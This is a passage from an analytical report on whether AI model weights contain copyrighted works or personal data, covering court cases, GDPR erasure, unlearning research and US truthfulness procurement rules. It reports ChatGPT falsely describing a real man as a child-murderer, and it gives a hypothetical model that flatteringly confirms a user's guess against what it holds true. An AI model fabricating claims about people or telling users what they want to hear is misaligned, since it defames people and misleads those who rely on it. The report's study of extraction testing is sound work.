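Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty dropped its two most direct copyright claims by the end of the trial. One was about copying its images for training. Stability did not deny the copying, but British copyright law covers only copying in the UK, and Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers abroad. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* adds that Stability's limited records made it hard to establish what had happened where. Getty says it dropped the other claim, about the images the model produced, because Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts.

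Getty's remaining claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* was about importing Stable Diffusion into the UK. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibit importing or distributing an "infringing copy" in certain circumstances. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026).

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted several steps of this argument. She agreed that an "article" under the Act can be intangible, according to Society for Computers & Law's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also counted downloads in the UK as importation, and thought that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it. The claim therefore depended on whether the model's weights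 were an infringing copy.

The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. She found that the weights never had, and wrote that they are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

Her finding rested on the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Brox, who explained why training does not leave the training data stored in the model. Nobody challenged him on this, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. Getty argued instead that the weights were an infringing copy because of how Stability had made them.

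The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty's argument succeeds there, a British court could decide such a case from the developer's training records, without finding out what the weights contain.

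### Why the two courts disagreed

The law accounts for part of the difference. GEMA could sue for reproduction in Germany, while Getty had only the narrower claim about importing an infringing copy. But both courts asked whether the model contained the work, and they may disagree about what "contain" means. The Munich court found it enough that the model could reproduce the lyrics in recognisable form. Smith's description of weights as patterns suggests she might require something closer to an ordinary stored file. She did not have to decide, because nobody had shown her a photograph that the model could reliably reproduce.

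The type of model may also matter, though less than it first appears. A hypothetical image model with four gigabytes of weights, trained on two billion images, has two bytes of weights per image, about enough for two letters of text. It cannot have stored every image, but it could have stored a few thousand that appeared many times in its training data. Some early Stable Diffusion outputs included Getty's watermarks, and the court found that a few of these infringed Getty's trade marks. The model had evidently learned to draw a mark that appears on many pictures, but this does not show that it had stored any of those pictures.

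The two rulings differ mostly because the evidence differed. GEMA could point to lyrics that the models had reproduced, while Getty did not challenge the evidence against storage. Getty would have had a much better case, even under Smith's own test, if it had produced close copies of ten of its photographs from simple prompts. If GEMA had failed to get any lyrics out of ChatGPT, the Munich court would have had little reason to conclude that the weights contained them.

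Some critics think the Munich court got the law wrong, whatever the evidence showed. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that it treated incidental memorisation as copying and stretched the meaning of "reproduction" well beyond its purpose. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, argue that training encodes patterns and is not in itself reproduction. That may be true of training in general, but a pattern can be detailed enough to recover a whole song from it. A compressed music file is also made of numbers that look nothing like sound, but it is still a copy because a player can turn it back into the recording. Wyczik's objection is stronger when a model produces a text only rarely or in fragments.

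### The case before the EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), but the case may not settle this disagreement. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google trained the Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and that Gemini then repeated them to users. A court in Budapest referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the referral to April 2025 and the hearing to 10 March 2026.

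According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, a judge at the hearing asked whether Google acknowledged the risk that its models memorise text. Google's lawyer answered that statistical systems cannot completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026). Landauro and Foo (2026) report in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that the court usually follows its advisers' opinions and should rule in the coming months.

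Szpunar focused on retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article from the web and uses it to write an answer. The text comes from the publisher's website, so the provider's logs are better evidence than the weights. In his view, an answer reproduces the article if it keeps so much of its recognisable expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may use the article's facts. Providers are responsible if such copying is inherent in their business model or if they have not taken adequate measures against it. Occasional accidents are not decisive. He thought Google had probably not infringed in this case.

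Szpunar's view seems more favourable to a "rare bug" defence than the Munich judgment was, although he was considering a model's answers rather than its weights, and under a separate right held by press publishers.

He did add that the exception for text and data mining would in principle cover training, provided that the developer had lawful access to the works and their owners had not opted out. A court can check both conditions from records. Under Open Future's reading of the Munich judgment, the court would also have to find out what the model had memorised.

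### Measuring extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training material. A tester typically gives the model the words that come just before a passage and compares its continuation with the original. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A tester who can read these probabilities can multiply those for the passage's words to calculate the chance that the model will produce the passage in one attempt, without having to generate it.

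Small differences in the probability of each word have a large effect over a whole passage. If a model gives each of fifty words a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage in about 61% of attempts (0.99^50). At 90% per word, the figure is about 0.5%. The probabilities in the Munich case were close to 100%, which implies that the models would have reproduced long stretches of lyrics quite often.

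A tester who sees only the output has to keep trying. If the model produces a passage with probability p in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the software has a 1% chance of producing the passage on each attempt, a tester has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the tester has only about a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 attempts. If the software always picks the most probable next word, it will give the same answer every time, so repeating the prompt adds nothing.

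*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these measurements on books, with more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models with published weights. By its measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only that book's first few words, the model could produce almost all of it nearly verbatim, with no randomness in its choice of words.

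Cooper and colleagues conclude that both sides in copyright lawsuits oversimplify. Memorisation varies by model and by book, so a court cannot infer from the Harry Potter result that Llama contains another novel, or that another company's model contains Harry Potter. The Munich judgment is also narrow, covering nine songs in two models.

### When a text is "in" the model

Harry Potter is an easy case for anyone who accepts that weights can contain a text. The model produced the book from a prompt of a few words, so the rest must have come from the weights. The question is harder when a model produces a passage only once in a hundred or once in a million attempts. A court cannot treat every possible output as part of the model, because a language model typically gives a nonzero probability to any sequence of words, including books that nobody has written yet.

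One solution is to compare how often a model produces a passage with how often it would do so by chance. Suppose a model that had never seen a fifty-word passage would guess each next word correctly one time in five. It would produce the whole passage by luck about once in 10^35 attempts. If the model being tested produces it once in a hundred attempts, luck is not a plausible explanation.

Short passages are harder to judge. A model that was never trained on a song might still guess each word of a predictable fifteen-word line from its chorus correctly 70% of the time. It would then get the whole line right in about 0.5% of attempts, so a rate of 1% from the model being tested would be weak evidence of memorisation. The fifteen words in the Munich case could prove memorisation only if they were distinctive or if the model produced them far more often than lucky guessing would. A tester could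 estimate the rate of lucky guesses by trying the same line on a model that was never trained on the song.

A court could instead treat a text as held in the weights only if the model produces it often, for example in more than half of attempts, as Calderon and colleagues did for stored facts. A passage that appears in 1% of attempts would fail that test, which would protect developers from claims about text that a user will rarely see. But if users sent the relevant prompt a million times, the model would still produce about 10,000 copies.

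The comparison with chance is the better test of whether the weights contain a copy, because an unread book is still a copy. How often the model outputs the text is more relevant to the harm and the amount of damages.

### Proving that a text is absent

A claimant can prove that a model's weights contain a long, distinctive passage by extracting it, but a developer who tries to extract it and fails has not proved that it is absent. Even 300 failures with one prompt suggest only that the model seldom produces the passage in response to that prompt, and another prompt might work much better. Cooper and colleagues therefore limit their finding that most models had not memorised most books to their own method of measurement.

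Safeguards make failed attempts at extraction even less informative. A filter that recognises and blocks song lyrics will stop extraction without removing anything from the weights. In the London case, blocking the prompts ended the dispute about outputs but did not change what the model had learned.

Training records are better evidence for the developer, because a model cannot have memorised a text that was nowhere in its training data. But popular books and songs are hard to exclude completely. A developer who removed every copy of a novel might still have trained a model on thousands of web pages that quote it.

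In an ordinary lawsuit, the developer rarely has to prove that its model contains no copy of a work, because the burden of proof is on the claimant, but it may have to after losing. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenAI could comply by taking the two models off its German servers, which an inspector could check. If it kept altered versions there instead, it would have to show that the lyrics were gone from the weights, and no number of unsuccessful prompts could prove that.

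## Data protection and the erasure of personal data from a model

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company to erase or correct the data it holds about them, free of charge, and can complain to a public authority if it refuses. A songwriter who wants lyrics removed from a model's weights, by contrast, usually has to sue.

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Three of them matter most for a trained model:

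- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

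A shop can comply with a request to correct or erase personal data by editing or deleting the customer's record, but a model's weights contain no such record. Official bodies have disagreed about whether the weights contain personal data at all.

### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. In this account, the two boys were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. Some of the personal details were accurate. Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap was close to the real one.

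In March 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained on Holmen's behalf to Datatilsynet, the data protection authority in Norway, where the GDPR also applies. noyb argued that OpenAI had breached the duty of accuracy. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, and suggested a fine. noyb treats OpenAI's warning to users that output may be inaccurate as an admission that the model cannot comply.

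By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. But noyb maintains the false information is still in the system, as TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports. Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision.

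One conversation cannot show whether noyb is right. The model may have learned false information linked to Holmen's name, or it may have learned nothing about him and made up a crime story to answer the question. It could also have learned his home town and family from a web page and made up the rest. Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that it is hard to tell invented data from memorised data without full access to the training data, which itself contains errors.

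A tester with access to the old model could still learn a good deal by switching off web search, asking about Holmen a thousand times, and then asking the same question about a hundred invented Norwegians. If the model described a murder in 40% of the answers about Holmen but only 1% of the others, its weights would almost certainly contain something that links his name, or part of it, to a murder. If the two rates were the same, the model would probably be inventing such stories about any stranger, and there would be no stored falsehood to erase. The same comparison could show whether Trondheim and the three sons were lucky guesses.

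In an earlier complaint, filed in Austria, noyb said that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birth date for the group's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible, according to noyb's account in TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*. The group thinks ChatGPT should have told users that it did not have the date. Erasure alone might not achieve this, because a model that has stored nothing about Schrems's birthday can still guess.

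### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not store personal data. Before a model processes text, software splits it into fragments, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. During training, the model learns how the fragments relate to one another across all its training text, and the authority argued that this process loses the references to particular people.

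HmbBfDI based the legal part of its argument on rulings of the EU Court of Justice about items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. It concluded from these rulings that information is personal data if it points to a particular person or to something that belongs to that person. It found no such link in the fragments or in the relations between them.

HmbBfDI also doubted that extraction proves a model stores personal data. An output might match the training data by coincidence, and checking this requires the training data, which developers seldom release in full. The court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and an extraction attack might fail on both grounds. In one study, 25 million queries cost $200, but HmbBfDI objected that the figure left out the researchers' time and expertise and the work of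 comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

On this view, nobody has to test what the weights contain. Someone in Holmen's position can demand the correction or erasure of what a chatbot outputs about them, but has no rights over the model itself. Storing a model on a company's server also doesn't count as processing personal data.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file cannot contain personal data. No single letter in a file refers to anyone, but a file that reads "Mia Müller has lied" contains personal data because of the order of its letters. HmbBfDI's better argument is that a model blends its training texts into general patterns. That may well describe what a model learns from a common surname, but a model that gives a president's correct date of birth every time, without searching the web, has kept a fact about one person. Getting personal data out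 of a model also does not always take an attack, since Holmen did it by typing one ordinary question.

### The European test for an anonymous model

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reached a different conclusion at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if two things are very unlikely:

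- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

For both, the likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person concerned, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The factors include cost, time and the available technology. A public model therefore needs to be more resistant to attack than a model that only a company's employees can reach. Some models can never qualify, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

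The developer has to test the model and record who ran the tests, how, and with what results. The national authority then reviews the evidence. It does not need to extract anyone's data to find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. It can do so if it cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous. The developer therefore has to show that personal data is absent from the model, whereas in a copyright case the claimant usually has to prove that the text is present.

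The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model to be insignificant for any person, which is hard to show by testing. Suppose a model's training data mentions ten million people, and the developer tests 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without obtaining any personal data. By the rule of three, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the tests would succeed for fewer than 0.1% of the people, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 people, so a clean sample is not enough. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, and it gives no figure for "insignificant".

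Developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model. If personal data remains in the model, a company that deploys someone else's model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

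HmbBfDI and the EDPB agree that the GDPR can apply to what a chatbot outputs about a person, so Datatilsynet could rule on the false story about Holmen without deciding what the model's weights contain. It would need to decide what they contain only if it ordered OpenAI to erase something from the model.

### What the authorities have done since

Pesch, who spoke to two people present, reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) abandoned its position at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025. A consumer group was trying to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but the court rejected the application the next day. The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion has replaced the 2024 paper.

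In practice, HmbBfDI still concentrates on the system around the model. Its annual report describes LLMoin, a chatbot for Hamburg's administration, which uses a denylist and a step that identifies what the user wants. These allow the city to act on objections and on requests for correction or erasure without changing the model. HmbBfDI finished its review of the chatbot in October 2025 and had no fundamental objection to it. It considered the safeguards against extracting personal data sufficient because only a limited group of staff use the chatbot.

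HmbBfDI also dealt with a claim that personal data is absent from a different kind of model. Hamburg's police want to improve software that looks for dangerous behaviour in video of two public squares by training it on their own footage. The research institute that develops the software said that its models store only abstract parameters, and that recovering particular footage is practically impossible because Hamburg's recordings make up so little of the training data. HmbBfDI raised no fundamental objection to the training. The institute may be right, but the recordings' small share of the data is weak evidence by itself. The nine songs in the Munich copyright case were also a tiny part of the training data for OpenAI's models, though song lyrics, unlike a street scene, appear on many websites.

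Elsewhere in Germany, Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority expects the provider of an AI system to assess whether third parties can extract personal data from it, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner (BfDI) held a public consultation on memorised data in 2025, announced in *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

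Other breaches are much easier to establish. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that Italy's authority ruled against the chatbot company Character.AI in July 2026, partly because its privacy notice was available only in English for more than a year after the company launched an Italian version. Officials could see that from the notice, without testing the model.

### What each remedy changes

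If an authority upholds a complaint like Holmen's, the company could respond in several ways, with very different effects on what the model has stored, what it can recall and what it states.

| Remedy | Stored knowledge | Recall | Statements to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter or denylist | Unchanged | Unchanged | Blocked when the filter recognises the person |
| Web search | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually follow the pages the search finds |
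| Fine-tuning on a correct answer | Old information may remain | Changed for similar questions | Corrected for similar questions |
| Unlearning | Meant to disappear, but may remain | Reduced | Reduced, but the model may invent something else |
| Retraining without the data | Gone, apart from copies the developer missed | Gone, apart from what the missed copies support | The model may still invent something |

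A filter is separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. It can be in place within hours and is easy to inspect. But a filter that searches answers for Holmen's full name would miss an answer that referred to him only as "he". Blocking every question that contains his name would also block true statements about him and answers about anyone with the same name.

Fine-tuning and unlearning both change a model's weights through further training. In unlearning, the developer typically trains the model to stop giving the unwanted answers, or disrupts its internal activity on the subject, and also trains it on other material to preserve its general abilities.

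Retraining starts again from random weights, with the person's data removed from the training text. It is the most thorough way to erase stored knowledge and by far the most expensive, but it might not have helped Holmen. If the model invented the murders because it knew nothing about him, a retrained model would know no more and could invent them again. His complaint is mainly about accuracy, so noyb was sensible to ask for fine-tuning.

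An authority could check such a fix by asking the model a wide range of questions about Holmen. If 300 independent answers to randomly chosen questions contained no false accusation, the true rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. That would be good evidence about what the model says, but it would not show whether the accusation is still stored in its weights.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

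In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to tell whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only suppresses them. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others, which nobody could work out from those used in retraining. If the model could answer again, the facts must still have been in the weights.

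For facts the models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. For example, a model that had answered 80% of the questions correctly would return to about 70%. The unlearning methods had therefore mostly suppressed the facts.

This is a fair test of erasure because the retraining data did not contain the recovered answers. It requires the ability to train the model further. The developer can do this, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights, but ordinary chatbot users cannot. The EDPB's test for anonymity takes such direct access to the model into account.

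Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more effective than it is when researchers teach a model new facts and then remove them. This is a convenient way to test the erasure of personal data, because researchers can invent people with random birthdays without affecting anyone's privacy. A company that relied on such a test might overestimate how well its method removes information about a real person that the model learned in its original training.

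The EDPB is cautious about these methods. It lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data among the safeguards a company might adopt. It also suggests that people should be able to report memorised data so that the company can reproduce the problem and try unlearning, but it does not claim that unlearning amounts to erasure.

### Leaving the data out

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biological threats from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected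 by existing methods applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

The contrast with the 88% recovery would be expected if filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights and unlearning mostly hides it. But the two experiments used different models, facts and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Filtering also did not stop a model from using the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A chatbot with web search could likewise repeat a claim about a person that was never in its weights.

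Text about a person is harder to filter out, in some ways, than text about a subject. Text about pathogens has a recognisable vocabulary, but a web page may call Holmen by his first name or describe him only as a neighbour. Removing every page that contains a common name would delete material about thousands of other people. The EDPB lists data filtering among the steps an authority should examine, along with replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones.

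Timing is another difficulty, because people usually discover what a model outputs about them after its training has finished. The EDPB suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights first. That would help those who know that a company has their data. A developer could also collect later requests and apply them all when it trains its next model, filtering the current model's outputs in the meantime. One retraining would then handle many requests, but each person might wait months for the erasure.

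### Whether an output filter could count as erasure

Companies have some legal support for using a filter. In the 2014 Google Spain case, the EU Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name, even if the pages stayed online. The ruling protected people by making information harder to find. A chatbot filter does something similar, and most of the harm to someone like Holmen comes from what other people read.

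Proportionality also favours a filter. The EDPB allows authorities to consider the risk to the person, the seriousness of the breach, and the technical and financial feasibility of a remedy. Retraining a large model because of one wrong birth date would be hard to justify under those criteria. HmbBfDI accepted LLMoin's denylist, so at least one authority will approve such a system for a limited group of users.

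The argument against a filter is that data is erased only when it no longer exists. Google could remove a link to a newspaper's page without controlling the page, but a developer controls the weights that hold the data. If the filter failed or somebody stole the weights, the data would be available again. The EDPB notes that such measures may reduce what people can obtain by querying a model without affecting what they can extract from it directly. The EDPB presents output filters as a supporting safeguard, not as a way to fulfil Article 17.

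The case against treating a filter as erasure is stronger when the weights hold the data and Article 17 requires its erasure. An authority might reasonably accept a filter for a time because retraining is disproportionate, but it should then describe the filter as a restriction on the data's use. If the model's weights are published, a filter cannot restrict that use, because anyone can run the model without it.

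A filter is more convincing as a response to the duty of accuracy, which requires every *reasonable* step. If ChatGPT invented the story about Holmen, the weights may contain no false record to erase, and reliably preventing ChatGPT from repeating the story may be the most that OpenAI can reasonably be expected to do. An authority could check whether the filter works by questioning the chatbot, but it could not check in this way whether OpenAI had erased something from the weights.

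### A narrower definition of personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, which could make some of these disputes less important. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could.

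The EDPB's test for anonymity covers what the developer "or another person" could do, so the proposal would remove part of the test. For example, a company that only stored an encrypted copy of a model for a customer might no longer be holding personal data. The change would probably not help OpenAI against a complaint like Holmen's, because an answer that gives his name, home town and family identifies him to anyone who reads it.

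Member states have also discussed the terms on which AI companies may use personal data. A leaked proposal came from Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. noyb, a campaign group that opposes the plan, says in *AI* (2026) that it puts the companies' interest in profit above people's fundamental rights. If such a change made more training lawful, fewer people could demand erasure on the ground that a company had processed their data unlawfully. The duty of accuracy is separate, and a lawfully trained model can still produce false statements about people, such as that an innocent man committed murder.

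## Truthfulness rules in American procurement and Chinese standards

European data protection law requires accuracy only for statements about people, but American and Chinese rules cover statements on any subject. Since 2025 the United States government has required the language models it buys to be truthful. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to work on making their output accurate, while also placing strict political limits on that output. The American rules barely define "truthful", while the Chinese rules come with a test that produces a score.

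### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker holds to be true. Suppose the deadline for a claim is 30 June, and an official at a benefits agency asks a model for the date. If the model learned it from an old leaflet, it may hold that the deadline is 31 March.

| What the model holds to be true | What it says | Accurate | Honest |
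|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 30 June | Yes | Yes |
| 31 March | 31 March | No | Yes |
| 31 March | 30 June | Yes | No |
| 30 June | 31 March | No | No |

The case in the third row could happen if the official mentions that she thinks the deadline is 30 June and the model, which tends to agree with users, confirms it. She gets the right date only because she guessed it, and a colleague who guesses wrongly will get the same agreement.

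Newer data would correct the outdated model but would not stop the flattery. The two faults also need different tests. A tester can measure accuracy by comparing answers with a key, but to measure honesty the tester also has to find out what the model holds to be true, which is hard.

### What the American order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's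 output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order does not define "truthful", but it goes on to mention historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, which suggests that it mainly means accuracy. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also depends on the state of the evidence, not on what the model knows. The benefits deadline is published, so the information is neither incomplete nor contradictory, and the clause would not require a model to indicate that it was unsure of the date.

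One of the order's examples is closer to dishonesty than to ignorance. According to the order, a model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images because its training put diversity ahead of accuracy. If the model had learned what these men looked like, the fault was that its images differed from what it had learned.

### What vendors must supply

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from every vendor:

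- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the developer's training affected factual accuracy, what standing instructions the model receives, what its filters block, and what a reseller has changed. It can also ask about changes made to comply with another government's regulations, which would include training a model to pass Chinese content tests. It can also request benchmark scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy". The memo mentions honesty as something to measure only there, and because of the "or", a vendor could reply with only an accuracy score.

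None of the four compulsory items would prove that a model is truthful. If a model card reported that the model answered 92% of a set of factual questions correctly, an office that asked 10,000 similar questions would get about 800 wrong answers. Neither the order nor the memo specifies whether that is truthful enough. The memo also tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable, so in most cases they could not run tests of the model's internals.

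Vendors can show neutrality more easily than truth-seeking. The order lets them meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents an official can read, such as the model's standing instructions, but there is no equivalent for the truth-seeking principle.

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo does not ban any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. The penalty depends mainly on what a vendor does after a complaint. The memo supports ending a contract when the vendor "refuses to take corrective action" over an identified failure, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. A vendor would therefore probably not lose a contract over a single wrong deadline, but it might if it refused to correct the error. The official who relied on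 the date could not sue under the order, which creates no rights for anyone against the government. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies applied it in 2026

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, the Department of Energy tells its staff to put minimum accuracy thresholds into contracts. This makes the duty much easier to check, because a contract can require, for example, 95% accuracy on a named set of questions. The letter gives no figure and leaves the threshold to be set for each purchase. It excludes the department's management and operating contracts for now, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

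The department also mentions prompt-pair analysis as a way to test for bias. A tester sends two requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request to criticise a Republican's tax plan and then a Democrat's, and compares the replies. The method can show that a model refuses one request and fulfils the other, but not whether either reply is true, so a model that invented facts about both plans equally would pass.

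The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, wrote three versions of its rule. The March draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The June draft still required models to be truthful and neutral. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause, issued on 28 September, replaced these requirements with a single duty for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

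An official can investigate a contractor's effort by asking what data it used, which tests it ran and which known errors it left uncorrected. A model can still be wrong about the benefits deadline without the contractor being in breach. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause adds that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. It is unclear whether this is part of the duty of effort or a separate duty with no allowance for failure.

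The clause took effect on 19 October. It lets the government run automated assessments for truthfulness and other factors it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that makes a model's output less truthful. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays removal costs of no more than 25% of the order's value. GSA had arranged licences for leading models at $1 or less, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). On a $1 order the cap would be 25 cents, so losing government business is the more serious threat.

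The Pentagon kept the original wording, so a company that sells to both agencies might have to make reasonable efforts for GSA but supply the Pentagon with a truthful model. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo of 20 October gives staff three templates to adapt and describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors must respond within 15 business days to written notice of an output that may break the rules.

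### Arguments over the American rule

The administration argues in *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) that biased models sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Under the order, the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but agencies are obliged not to buy models that put an ideological agenda ahead of the truth. That is a reasonable position for a buyer, since agencies set standards for most of what they purchase. The order also required the budget office to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive.

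Some critics object that nobody can apply the standard consistently. The privacy group EPIC and its coalition partners argued that undefined requirements, judged by the government's own benchmarks, would give officials wide discretion and invite political pressure on developers. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed GSA's retreat, telling FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The final clause still requires documents tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA has deleted the list of principles. It also allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what that phrase meant. *DOD's New AI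 Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a similar worry that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly.

Hickok (2026) thinks the budget office's memo is too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Her criticism and EPIC's are in tension, since outside testing would reduce reliance on vendors but give more power to whoever wrote the tests. If the government kept its questions secret, vendors could not prepare their models for them but would also struggle to contest unfair results. Publishing the marking rules in advance, and the questions afterwards, would largely address both objections.

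### China's question banks

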